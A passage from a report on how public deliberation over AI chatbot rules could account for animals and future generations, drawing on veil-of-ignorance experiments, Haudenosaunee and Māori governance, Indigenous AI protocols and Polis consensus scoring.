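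Three of the four schemes were fairly easy to like, because respondents read that each would enlarge the economy and return the revenue through tax cuts or payments. The fourth would send all the revenue to the treasury and shrink the economy by 1.9 per cent. Imagining 2050 raised support for this scheme about as much as for the others, so people who did the exercise seem to have accepted some cost. That cost was hypothetical, since nobody paid anything and each respondent received the same shopping voucher whatever they chose.

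Before the respondents chose, the researchers also reminded them that the current generation's emissions affect the future climate, and told them whom they now represented. The comparison group received neither message and did no writing. Some of the 11 to 13 points may therefore have come from the reminder, or from respondents guessing which answer a representative of the future should give, rather than from imagination.

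Other attempts have worked less well. Kuo and colleagues describe a study in Bangladesh in which an imagined future generation influenced decisions in rural areas but had little effect in cities. In another study, the method did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Given the urban result, organisers of AI exercises cannot assume that a method developed with Japanese students will work with a national sample recruited online.

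*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vivid message could increase concern for future generations. The study analysed responses from 1,654 American parents who read about two possible climates in 2050. Some read a factual report, some a letter from an imaginary future person, and some a letter that a language model had written in the voice of their own child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter in the child's voice worked no better than the one from the imaginary person. Parents who read either letter also thought the better of the two climates was less likely.

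These parents read a letter from a future person, whereas people in the successful experiments spoke or wrote on a future person's behalf, which may be why the results differ. Powdthavee and colleagues mention a study in 63 countries in which writing a letter to future generations was among the most successful ways of raising support for climate policy. But their experiment also had a more demanding comparison group, since the parents without a letter still read about the same two futures, while the comparison group in Taiwan read no such description. Either way, an organiser should not treat a rise in empathy as evidence that participants will choose different rules.

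Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, measured something closer to moral priorities. In two experiments with about 1,600 Americans each, some participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a short speech as its leader. In the first experiment, they then placed people living 100 to 100,000 years from now slightly closer to the center of their "moral circle". In the second, participants divided 100 points of moral concern among different groups. Those who had imagined leading the committee gave future generations more points than the comparison group did, and gave their family, friends and acquaintances fewer (61 versus 66).

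The role-play itself may not have caused the effects. Before writing their speeches, participants playing committee leaders read that future people's lives have "just as much value as our lives today", which is close to telling them the answer. Another group read the same principles after a thought experiment about broken glass on a path, which might cut a child next week or a century from now. This had about as much effect as the role-play, and fewer people seem to have dropped out. Committee leaders made up only 26 to 28 per cent of those who finished, although random assignment should have produced about a third. Law and colleagues suspect that writing the speech put people off. They leave open whether the effects last.

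### Imagining life as an animal

Volunteers who spoke for cows or insects in staged councils often said that the experience had changed them, but few of these events had a comparison group. Psychologists have run some controlled experiments. In *Empathizing With Nature* (2000), Schultz told some participants to take the perspective of an animal harmed by pollution and others to remain objective. Those who took the animal's perspective expressed more concern about how environmental problems affect living things in general.

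In *Experiencing Nature* (2016), Ahn, Bostick and colleagues used virtual reality to put people in the body of a cow or a coral, while others watched the same experience on video. The people in virtual reality felt more connected to nature. That feeling was associated with more involvement in environmental issues, and the researchers could still detect this a week later. The effects were small to moderate.

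Both experiments suggest that concern for one animal can spread to nature as a whole. But concern for nature need not include concern for individual animals, and neither experiment tested whether someone who had imagined being a cow would object to crowding fish. A week is also short compared with how long a rule for a chatbot lasts.

Concern for future people shows little sign of spreading to animals. In the two American experiments, Law and colleagues found no significant change in concern for animals and nature after the role-play or the thought experiment. When they repeated the thought experiment with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom, participants gave animals and plants 0.8 more points out of 100. An organiser who wants participants to consider both animals and future people should therefore plan an exercise for each.

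### The veil as Rawls used it

The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to find fair principles for a society. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that the people choosing the principles do not know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, abilities or psychological dispositions. They know only what they have in common as "free and equal moral persons". Because they might turn out to be rich or poor, they have reason to reject both rules that favour the rich and rules that confiscate everything the rich own.

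Rawls thought that people in this position would prioritize whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever produced the most benefit overall, since that would give each person the best prospects on average. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter, accepts the criticism that the veil on its own leads people to ignore too much of the real world. It still defends the veil as a check on how personal concerns bias our thinking about justice.

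In Rawls's version of the veil of ignorance, the people choosing principles of justice know that they will be human. Rawls thought that cruelty to animals was wrong, but he treated duties towards them as a matter of compassion and humanity outside his theory of justice. In *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position* (1979), Donald VanDeVeer objected that excluding animals was arbitrary. Some humans will also never be able to reason about justice, and few people would leave them unprotected for that reason. He argued that the people choosing should know that they will be able to suffer, but not which species they will belong to.

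Mark Rowlands later built a similar argument from Rawls's reasons for the veil. The veil hides wealth and talent because nobody deserves to be born with them, so the rules should not favour people who have them. Rowlands argues that nobody deserves to be born human or able to reason either. If the veil should hide every undeserved advantage, it should hide these too, and people who might turn out to be hens would choose rules that protect hens.

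One objection to including animals behind the veil of ignorance is that justice applies only to those who can cooperate. On this view, principles of justice set fair terms among people who can make demands of one another, keep agreements and complain when others break them, and hens can do none of this. Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue* (1992), defends a version in which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another. On his account, letting the parties suppose that they might be animals would assume that animals have moral standing, when the theory is supposed to explain who has it.

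Other critics say that nobody can choose principles as a hen, because a hen cannot choose principles. Rowlands replies that only the person choosing has to reason, not the being they turn out to be. Someone behind the ordinary veil can likewise choose rules that protect infants. This seems right, but it does not answer Carruthers, because it shows only that people could include animals behind the veil, not that they must.

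### Hiding one's generation

Rawls's veil of ignorance hides which generation people belong to, so future people have a firmer place in his theory than animals do. But he assumed that everyone behind the veil belongs to the same generation, even though they do not know which. Nothing they decide can change how much earlier generations saved, so a purely self-interested group would leave nothing to its successors. Rawls first solved this by assuming that people care about their descendants. Later he required them to choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

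The objection about reasoning does not apply to future people, who will reason as well as we do. The objection about cooperation applies at least in part, since people in 2150 cannot repay us, just as the later groups in Kochi could not repay the earlier ones. Yet most people who think justice requires cooperation would hesitate to say that we may leave our descendants a ruined planet. Their hesitation weakens the objection as applied to animals, though a defender can reply that each generation cooperates with the next while their lives overlap.

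A veil of ignorance that hides participants' generation can miss the loss caused by extinction, because today's decisions influence who will be born and how many. Suppose participants could turn out to be anyone who will ever live. If a rule led to human extinction in 2100, nobody would be born after that date, so no participant could turn out to be someone who lost the chance to live. The veil works better for harms to people who will exist anyway, such as those living near a nuclear waste store. An organiser who wants to know what participants think about extinction should ask them directly.

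### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Gabriel, who asked in 2020 whether AI should serve the interests of animals and people not yet born, also proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI. He and his colleagues at DeepMind then tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023). They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

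Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus. Some fields had many trees and others few. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, which was either to help the players who started with the least or to collect as many trees as possible. In practice, the second principle meant helping those in the richest fields. Some participants already knew their own field when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards.

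In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. The table gives the effect as an odds ratio. If 50 per cent of people chose that principle without the veil, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent chose it behind the veil.

| Study | People analysed | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
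| 1 | 209 | Basic version, with a written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of the first study | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Participants moved a figure around and harvested trees in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew that the other three players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the verbal descriptions | No clear effect |

The choices also tended to last within the session. After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. People who had chosen the largest total harvest were much less likely to keep that choice. The fourth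 and fifth studies showed no clear difference in whether people kept their choice.

Google DeepMind (2023) presents the veil as a way to reach consensus in groups with diverse opinions. The first study gives some support for this, since political views explained at most 2.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained about 51 per cent. But participants chose between only two principles, and their task, harvesting imaginary trees, is much less divisive than meat or abortion.

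Every position behind this veil belonged to a human player, so nobody could be assigned the place of an animal or a member of a future generation. The trees counted only as something to harvest. The studies are therefore evidence that the veil can make people fairer to those whose position they might have been given, but not that it makes them consider anyone the organiser left out.

The study with bots makes this limit clearer. Bots lose nothing from a poor harvest, yet people behind the veil still favoured the worst field more often than people who knew which field was theirs. Some were presumably protecting themselves in case they got the worst field, and others may have applied a familiar rule about fairness without asking who would benefit. Neither motive would help hens unless participants thought they could end up as a hen or thought fairness applied to hens.

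In the fifth study, the veil did not clearly affect participants who saw only bar charts and abstract labels, though they still mentioned fairness more often. Organisers should therefore describe each rule in words and not rely on a diagram of who gains.

### One prompt in three versions

An organiser could adapt the veil for an exercise on chatbot rules with the following prompt:

"A chatbot advises farmers, shoppers and governments. Its advice can affect others outside the conversation. Should it (a) give only the advice the user asked for, (b) also mention any serious harm to others, or (c) refuse to help if others could suffer serious harm? Which would you choose if you did not yet know who you would be?"

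The last line would then say who the participant might be.

1. Human-only: "You could be any person alive today."
2. All-generations: "You could be any person alive today or born in the next 200 years."
3. All-sentient: "You could be any creature alive today that can feel pain or pleasure, such as a person, a dog, a hen or a fish."

The human-only version protects people whom a user might ignore, such as a neighbour or a worker in another country. Participants can still choose (b) because they care about hens, but their imagined position gives them no reason to. This version builds in the assumption that animals and future people matter only if living people care about them, though it looks neutral because it resembles an ordinary survey question.

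In the all-generations version, a participant might turn out to be someone living beside the nuclear waste that a ministry is asking about. This version assumes that a person's date of birth should not affect how much they count, a view many people accept in principle but few follow in practice. The organiser also chooses the 200-year limit. A 10,000-year limit would put far more future people behind the veil and make people alive today a tiny share of the total, while a 30-year limit would mostly add the participants' own children and grandchildren.

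The all-sentient version builds in the most assumptions. An organiser who names fish has already taken a position on whether fish can feel pain. Animals may also far outnumber people. If a chatbot's advice on a barn affects one farmer, 99 customers and 9,900 hens, someone with an equal chance of being any of them has a 99 per cent chance of being a hen. Rawls's reasoning would favour the hens because they are probably worst off, and Harsanyi's would probably favour them because there are so many. The organiser therefore settles most of the question by deciding who is behind the veil, which leaves participants little to deliberate about.

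The wording also leaves the odds vague. One participant may picture an even chance of being a human or an animal, while another may realise that fish greatly outnumber people. The organiser could state the odds, or describe one barn and ask participants to imagine being one of several named individuals connected with it, such as the farmer, a low-income customer or a hen. Giving each individual the same chance would stop the number of hens from deciding the matter, but it would also count 9,900 hens as one.

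Even if it is fair to put such a prompt to the public, an organiser can easily misreport the answers. If 70 per cent choose (b) in the all-sentient version, the organiser might report that they think a chatbot should mention animal welfare to real farmers, when they have only said what they would want if they might be a hen. To find out whether they support the rule in real life, the organiser can lift the veil, as Weidinger and colleagues did, and ask, "You are yourself again. Would you keep this rule?" If only 45 per cent would, that figure is the better guide to what the public would accept.

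With 1,000 participants, the organiser could randomly assign about 333 people to each version. This would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 11 percentage points between two versions, about the size of the smallest effect in Taiwan. The second and third versions each differ from the first in only one respect, so comparing each with the first would show separately how much participants' choices depend on hiding their generation and on hiding their species.

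## Learning from Indigenous deliberative practice

In the political traditions of the Haudenosaunee of North America and the Māori of New Zealand, people begin with their ancestors, the land or river they belong to, and the obligations that follow. Behind a veil of ignorance, people would have to set all of this aside before choosing a rule. The Haudenosaunee and Māori traditions also differ from each other, and neither represents Indigenous peoples in general.

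### The words that open a Haudenosaunee council

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations: the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and Tuscarora. According to The Pluralism Project, skilled speakers have recited their founding law, the Great Law of Peace, for centuries, using beaded belts to help them remember it. There are several written versions, including one that the archaeologist Arthur C. Parker published in 1916 and that Murphy reproduces in *About the Iroquois Constitution*.

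In Parker's version, the Onondaga chiefs begin every council by greeting the other chiefs and thanking the earth, the streams and lakes, the crops, the medicinal plants, the trees, the animals, the winds, the sun and moon, and the Creator. They then declare the council open. The Haudenosaunee name for these thanks means "words spoken before all others", according to Smithsonian magazine's article on the Thanksgiving Address (2018). The New York State Museum's *The Thanksgiving Address* adds that speakers still use a version of them to open and close all governmental gatherings of the six nations.

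McMaster University's *Haudenosaunee Thanksgiving Address* (2026) gives the address in English. The speaker thanks the people present, then the earth, then the waters, and ends each part with the words "Now our minds are one." Unlike a volunteer who speaks as a river in an interspecies council, the speaker thanks the waters on behalf of everyone in the room, so everyone present has acknowledged what they depend on before anyone proposes a decision.

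Gratitude to animals does not rule out killing them. Parker's version of the Address thanks them for serving as food and for giving their pelts. Someone could sincerely give these thanks and still want a chatbot to help a farmer keep more hens. The museum explains that the Address is meant to bring people's minds and hearts together, but does not test whether it changes what councils decide.

### Coming generations and the seventh generation

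The popular "seventh generation" rule is to consider how a decision will affect the world seven generations from now. The Japanese economist who devised Future Design encountered a version of it. Indigenous Corporate Training, in *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?*, traces the idea to the Great Law and complains that companies now use it to sell products from dish soap to cars.

Parker's text does not specify a number of generations. When a new chief takes office, the other chiefs tell him to keep in view "the coming generations, even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface". The text also says that chiefs should make laws together in the interest of future generations. The number seven describes a chief's skin, which should be "seven spans" thick so that he can bear anger and criticism.

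The National Association of Scholars, an American academic group, emphasizes this gap in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*. It accepts that the Great Law tells chiefs to consider the unborn, but suggests that the seven-generation rule may come from someone misremembering the line about thick skin. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Parker's text for the rule, but it is weaker evidence about the tradition as a whole, because one written version cannot establish what people have taught orally.

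Oren Lyons, an Onondaga chief and faithkeeper, teaches both ideas. In *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation* (Lyons, 2008), a talk at the University of Arizona, he recounts how the Peacemaker, the confederacy's founder, told leaders to have skin seven spans thick. He then quotes a separate instruction to make decisions "on behalf of the seventh generation coming", so he has evidently not confused the two. Because the phrase was already popular by 2008, the talk cannot show how old the second instruction is, but it does show that a Haudenosaunee leader regards it as part of the law he inherited.

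Other Haudenosaunee speakers describe the duty to future generations without specifying how many. Rick Hill Sr., a Tuscarora, says in PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865* that people today are a bridge between the first people who walked the earth and those not yet born. In *Little Big Man* (2020), a Haudenosaunee writer quotes John Arthur Gibson's version of the Great Law, under which the founders' arrangements are to last as long as the earth exists and the grasses grow.

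An organiser could accurately say that the Great Law as Parker published it requires chiefs to consider the unborn, and that Lyons teaches this as a duty to the seventh generation. At 25 years per generation, that means people living around 2200, much later than the residents of 2060 whom people in Yahaba spoke for. Lyons also reminds his listeners that they are the seventh generation after somebody. The thought that people long dead considered them gives listeners a reason to do the same, which imagining a stranger in 2200 may not.

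### Chiefs, clan women and second thoughts

The Haudenosaunee instruction about the unborn applies to every chief, so the council has no separate seat for future people. In an assembly with a spokesperson for future generations, the other members may decide that thinking about the future is the spokesperson's job. The Haudenosaunee arrangement avoids this, though people can also neglect a duty that they all share.

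Other people can hold a chief to his duties. In Parker's version, women of particular families hold the chiefs' titles and choose which of their sons will receive them, subject to approval by male relatives and other clans. If a chief neglects the people's welfare, men or women of the confederacy can complain. After three warnings, the women can have the war chiefs remove him. A living relative can complain on behalf of someone not yet born, and the chief may lose his office as a result.

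The council's procedure can also make its members reconsider a decision. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs consider a question first, followed by the Oneida and Cayuga. If the two sides agree, they refer their decision to the Onondaga chiefs. The Onondaga can reject it, but if both sides then reach the same decision again, the Onondaga must confirm it. A spokesperson who can send a draft back once has much the same power as the Onondaga. One group of Mohawk chiefs only listens to the others and points out errors. A citizens' assembly could ask two or three members to listen in this way for effects on animals or future people that a draft has missed.

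### A river as an ancestor

Māori tribes, or iwi, along the Whanganui River on New Zealand's North Island trace their connection to the river through genealogy. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Gerrard Albert, who led the negotiations for the Whanganui iwi, told reporters that they consider the river an ancestor "and always have". One of their sayings is "I am the River and the River is me." People who see a river this way have duties to it because they are related to it, whether or not they have imagined its point of view.

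The iwi spent generations trying to regain authority over the Whanganui River. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists their grievances against the Crown (the state), which took control of the river, removed minerals and traditional structures from it, and diverted its headwaters to generate electricity. The two sides signed a settlement in 2014, and the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* put it into law.

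The Act recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" that includes its physical and spiritual elements. It also makes the river a legal person that can own property. The parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned now belong to the river, and nobody can sell them.

Because a river cannot sign documents or attend hearings, two people act in its name, jointly holding an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister, after consulting other ministers, nominates the other for the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comments. After considering whether the nominees can do the job together, the two sides jointly appoint both.

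The representatives serve for three years and can serve again. Neither side can dismiss a representative without the other's agreement, so a minister cannot alone remove an inconvenient one. The representatives must act in the river's interests, keep the iwi informed and publish an annual report, which goes to Parliament.

The first two people appointed as Te Pou Tupua, in 2017, were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira (Finlayson and Albert, 2017, *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*). They took office before dawn beside the river, according to Scoop's *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua*, which describes Hawira as a tribal historian. Keria Ponga succeeded Turia in 2021 (RNZ, *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*). Both 2021 appointees know the region's language and customs, according to *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (Waatea News, 2021). Those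 qualifications would be hard to acquire in the few preparation sessions that spokespersons for cows received in Gelderland.

### How people decide about the river

The river's two representatives have limited control over its use. Under the Act, anyone can still use the water without the representatives' consent, though some uses of the riverbed may require it. Existing permits and private property rights also continued. The Act therefore did not by itself stop the diversion of the headwaters, one of the iwi's main complaints.

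A separate strategy group, Te Kōpuka, writes the plan for the river's health. It has up to 17 members. Iwi appoint up to six of them and local councils up to four. The rest come from the conservation department, the body for fishing and hunting, a power company, and environmental, tourism, recreation and farming interests. The river's representatives have no seat, but the group must pay particular attention to the river's legal status and the values the Act recognises.

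The group must try to reach consensus. If the chair thinks further discussion will not produce it, members can decide by a 75 per cent majority. With all 17 voting, that takes 13 votes, so the 11 members from outside the iwi could not outvote the six whom the iwi appoint. The iwi could not impose a plan either, because they would need seven more votes. In an assembly of 50, four reserved votes would give spokespersons much less bargaining power.

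The group's procedures must also reflect Māori custom. *Practicing Democracy from Childhood* (Smith, Napan and Hunter, 2026) describes hui (Māori gatherings) as places where people debate inclusively and work towards consensus. Māmari Stephens argues in *Kei a Koe, Chair!* that the norms of a hui, including those about kinship and authority, can limit what a group may decide. If so, an organiser who copied only the form of a hui, such as the open discussion, would leave out the rules that set those limits.

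*Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) draws on more than 30 interviews to examine how the Act works in practice. At the port of Whanganui, a group of local subtribes oversees how a redevelopment project, which includes dredging and stabilising the riverbanks, applies the river's values. Employees and contractors learn these values at inductions. The project also aims to restore abundance in the river, whereas New Zealand's planning law calls for avoiding, remedying or mitigating harm.

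Cribb and colleagues think the model could change how people treat the river. But their account concerns institutions and attitudes and gives no measurements of water quality or fish numbers. The iwi's own trust also supported the research. The process has been slow. The Act required the strategy group to publish a draft plan within 18 months, by about the end of 2018, but the draft was still in its first round of public consultation when Cribb and colleagues described it in 2024. Reynecke is more sceptical and asks whether making the river a legal person has changed who holds power or is purely symbolic.

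The Act is also a poor guide to representing individual animals. It leaves rights to wildlife, including fish, unchanged and allows customary fishing to continue. Someone who speaks for the river as a living whole may want plenty of eels in it without objecting to people catching them.

### What Indigenous authors ask of AI makers

In their 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite proposed using Indigenous kinship protocols, the customs for forming and maintaining relationships with humans and non-humans, to rethink how developers design AI. "Man is neither height nor centre of creation", they wrote. The essay helped lead to two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019 and then to a 2020 position paper by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group.

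Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop, including members of Hawaiian, Māori, Aboriginal Australian, Cree, Lakota and Basque communities. They say that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them speaks for a whole community, so their paper mixes guidelines with essays, poems, stories and software prototypes.

Several of their requests would change the scope of a public exercise on AI:

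- Developers should design AI systems in partnership with specific communities, so that a system can help to care for a particular place.
- A primary design goal should be for systems to understand how humans and non-humans depend on one another.
- Ethical review should cover the whole life of a system, from the mining of its materials to their return to the earth.
- Indigenous communities should control how others collect, analyse and share their data.

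The request about materials would add subjects that Collective Constitutional AI probably excluded. Under the working group's guidelines, a demand that the developer keep its data centres away from wetlands would clearly be on topic.

The request about interdependence could also affect a chatbot's answers. If a farmer asks how much water to pump from a river, a chatbot built on this principle might mention the people, fish and wetlands downstream. The guidelines do not settle whether it should mention hens' welfare to a farmer who asks only how many will fit in a barn. The working group criticises existing AI guidelines for putting human flourishing above everything else, but its alternative is a set of relationships, so each community would have to decide what its relationship with hens requires.

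Views differ on what AI is. *Making Kin with the Machines* raises the possibility of bringing AI into people's circle of relationships, and the Coquille scholar Ashley Cordes considers what an AI might need. Other workshop participants thought of AI as a medium, like painting or dance, or as an unobtrusive helper at a ceremony. Some worried that elders might end up talking only to machines.

Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist, is warier. In his essay *AI*, written for the position paper, he asks whether AI will be a new coloniser. He warns that systems that depend on collecting huge amounts of data could take traditional knowledge from Indigenous peoples on a global scale. On this view, inviting more Indigenous people to contribute statements to a company's platform could make the problem worse, because the company would gain their knowledge and decide how to use it.

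An all-Indigenous team at the workshops tried to put the principles into practice by designing Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises objects in pictures and gives the Hawaiian words for them. The team consulted people with local knowledge from the start, but still had to use digital dictionaries that were often products of colonial history and software built on non-Indigenous assumptions about language. According to the working group's website, the workshops also led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences.

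### Why a spokesperson's seat is not the same thing

A volunteer who speaks for cows at a staged assembly has the role for only a few sessions, while Haudenosaunee chiefs and the Whanganui River's representatives hold offices that other people recognise and can take away.

| | Volunteer in a staged assembly | Haudenosaunee chief, in Parker's version | Representative of the Whanganui River |
|---|---|---|---|
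| Who chooses them | The organiser | Women who hold the title, with others' approval | The iwi and the Crown, jointly |
| How long they serve | One event or a few sessions | Usually until death, resignation or removal | Three years, renewable |
| Who can remove them | The organiser | The women who hold the title, after three warnings | The iwi and the Crown, if both agree |
| Why they have a duty | They agreed to play a role | Their office, clan and the Great Law | The Act, and the iwi's kinship with the river |

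Recognition affects how well a spokesperson can resist pressure. A developer that dislikes what a volunteer says about hens can choose somebody else next time, whereas the Crown needs the iwi's agreement to replace a river representative. Lyons likewise told his audience that he takes his instructions from the councils, so he could not announce what wolves want on his own authority, even though he belongs to the Wolf Clan.

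Kinship and place also limit what these offices can do. The river's representatives speak for one river, where people have long histories and can see the results of a decision. A chatbot gives advice about rivers and barns all over the world, and no community is related to all of them. An organiser can copy the rules on appointment and dismissal fairly easily, for example by letting a welfare science body and a farming body jointly appoint a spokesperson for hens, but that spokesperson would have no ancestral duty to the hens.

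### The objection to borrowing

One objection is that outsiders adopt the ceremony without recognizing the authority and land rights that go with it. For example, a company might open a consultation on chatbot rules by having an employee read the Haudenosaunee Thanksgiving Address. Participants may feel that this makes the event wiser and kinder, but the Haudenosaunee gain no say over the rules, the company or the land.

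The ceremony is hard to separate from the institutions around it. The Pluralism Project describes Haudenosaunee political decision-making as religious at its core, and in Parker's version the clans own the soil of the country. Lyons spent part of his talk on court cases in which Indigenous nations lost land claims because judges relied on an old doctrine that let Christian rulers claim lands their explorers had "discovered". An organiser who quotes Lyons on the seventh generation but ignores the land claims is using only the part of his talk that requires nothing of the organiser.

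Copying the Whanganui model carries a similar risk. Cribb and colleagues call it "an Indigenous law model, not a rights of nature model". A city that declared its river a legal person and appointed two officials to speak for it would copy the most famous part of the model but lack the iwi's law, their seats on the strategy group and the settlement of their claims.

Outsiders can still learn from these traditions. Indian Time (2023), a Haudenosaunee newspaper, explains that anyone could gain the protection of Haudenosaunee law by approaching the original five nations, learning the law and agreeing to live by it. The working group also hopes that non-Indigenous technologists will use its guidelines to begin conversations with communities. In both cases, outsiders take on obligations along with the ideas.

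One common answer is co-design, in which the organiser and a community plan the process together. This can correct mistakes early. For example, a community might explain that a speech belongs at the start of a council rather than in a slideshow. But co-design can leave the final decision with the organiser, who may accept the opening speech and reject everything the community says about data or land.

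A deliberation can go further by giving Indigenous people control of the process. The working group's organisers gave the workshops an Indigenous majority because they had seen others misuse Indigenous knowledge through misunderstanding and "cherry-picking". Participants agreed that recordings would be for internal use only, and that everyone would review the paper before publication so that some knowledge could stay within the group. Much of the money came from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so outside funding need not prevent Indigenous control. Maria Bargh's *For a Tika Transition* recommends dedicated funding for Māori groups and law that supports a distinct space for governance by Māori custom. An AI developer could fund a deliberation that a community runs under its own rules, and commit beforehand to answering the community's recommendations.

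Many organisers will have no relationship with a Haudenosaunee or Māori community and no time to build one, but they can still use some of the practical ideas under their own name. Each participant could begin by naming someone or something outside the room that a chatbot's answers might affect, and the final report could explain how each rule takes those effects into account. The Act similarly requires New Zealand officials to state in their written decisions how they have provided for the river's status and values. These steps don't require borrowing a ceremony, but an organiser who wants to use the Thanksgiving Address itself should ask a Haudenosaunee community whether, how and by whom it should be spoken.

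## Turning votes into rules for a model

Even if most participants in an exercise on chatbot rules agree that "the AI should consider animal suffering when it gives advice", the finished model may have no rule on the subject. After the vote, the organiser has to score the statements, set a cutoff, merge statements that overlap and reword them for training. Any of these steps can remove an interest, even if hardly anyone voted against it.

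### How Polis scores a statement

Polis begins by sorting participants into opinion groups. As Small and colleagues explain, it codes an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. It replaces each missing vote with the statement's average, and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

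Because the groups depend on votes about every subject, people who care about animals would not normally have a group of their own. They would be scattered across groups that differ over something else, such as whether AI should put marginalised communities first. Collective Constitutional AI produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to slightly more than the 1,002 participants that Huang and colleagues report.)

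Polis then calculates a statement's group-aware consensus (GAC) by multiplying one number, P, from each group:

GAC = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × … × P(last group)

P = (1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group, including passes)

P is an estimate of the share of the group that agrees. The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and they make little difference once a group has cast about 70 votes. They can still lower the score enough to reject a statement that arrives late and gets few votes. If ten people in each of two groups vote on it and nine in each group agree, P is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, and the GAC is 0.69. The examples below leave out the extra 1 and 2 for simplicity.

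With two groups and the cut-off of about 0.723 used in Collective Constitutional AI, a statement passes with just over 85 per cent agreement in each group. Stronger support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other, but even if everyone in one group agrees, the other must reach about 72 per cent. The same cut-off would be stricter with more groups, since a statement would need about 90 per cent agreement in each of three groups, or 94 per cent in each of five.

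The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page on the same score under another name, describes a small group's power to block statements as protection against "tyranny of the majority". But that power doesn't help a minority add a rule. If a tenth of participants care deeply about hens and the rest are indifferent, the score gives that tenth no way to get a rule about hens onto the list.

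### What a pass costs

Suppose that in both groups 80 per cent agree with the statement about animal suffering, 5 per cent disagree and 15 per cent pass. Its score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so it fails, although 94 per cent of those who took a side agreed. If 86 per cent of both groups agree with another statement, 14 per cent disagree and nobody passes, it scores 0.74 and is included, despite nearly three times as much opposition.

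A pass adds to the number of votes but not to the number of agreements, so it lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement. Polis treats a pass as halfway between yes and no when it forms the groups. Huang and colleagues also treat passes as neutral in their measure of polarisation, where a pass makes a statement count as less divisive.

This matters for animals and future people if participants pass more often on unfamiliar subjects. That seems likely, but there is no direct evidence for it. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but they published the votes, so anyone could. Adjusting for passes lowered their median polarisation score only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that a typical statement drew roughly one pass in ten votes.

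In the global survey on animal communication, about half of respondents took no side on whether understanding animals was a good use of AI, which hints that passes could be much more common on a subject like this. If 45 per cent of each of two Polis groups had agreed, matching the share who approved in the survey, the GAC score would have been about 0.20. The survey used different questions and answer options, so this only illustrates how much indecision can lower a GAC score.

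### From 95 ideas to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that their list would match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's. They did this partly to reduce the risk that training would fail, because they had not adapted the training method to a list of a different size.

That is a sensible engineering reason, but it means that whether a statement about animals was included could depend on how many ideas the company had written down. The median score of all 275 statements was 0.70, a little below the cut-off, so a somewhat longer company list would have let in several more of the public's ideas.

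Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using the high-scoring ones more often in training. A statement that scored 0.64 would then be used about 85 per cent as often as one that scored 0.75, instead of being left out. But the model would also learn from statements few people wanted, such as one that AI should be an ordained minister, and from pairs that contradict each other.

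Three researchers then merged similar statements, but only those that had passed the cut-off, so that an idea would not gain extra weight because several people had written it. If "The AI should not cause animals to suffer" had narrowly missed the cut-off while "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" passed, the word "animals" could not have appeared in the merged rule, even if most participants agreed with both statements.

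Merging can also change what a rule is about. One participant's statement, "The ai should not hurt humans", limits what the AI does, but the merged version limits what it encourages users to do. In another merger, the researchers combined two general statements about AI being good with one about "the good of humans". Under the resulting rule, the model should give responses that are "most oriented towards the good" and that most contribute to the good of humans. The rule names only humans, though the participants who wrote the general statements may have meant the good of all living things.

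### Whether "anyone" includes a hen

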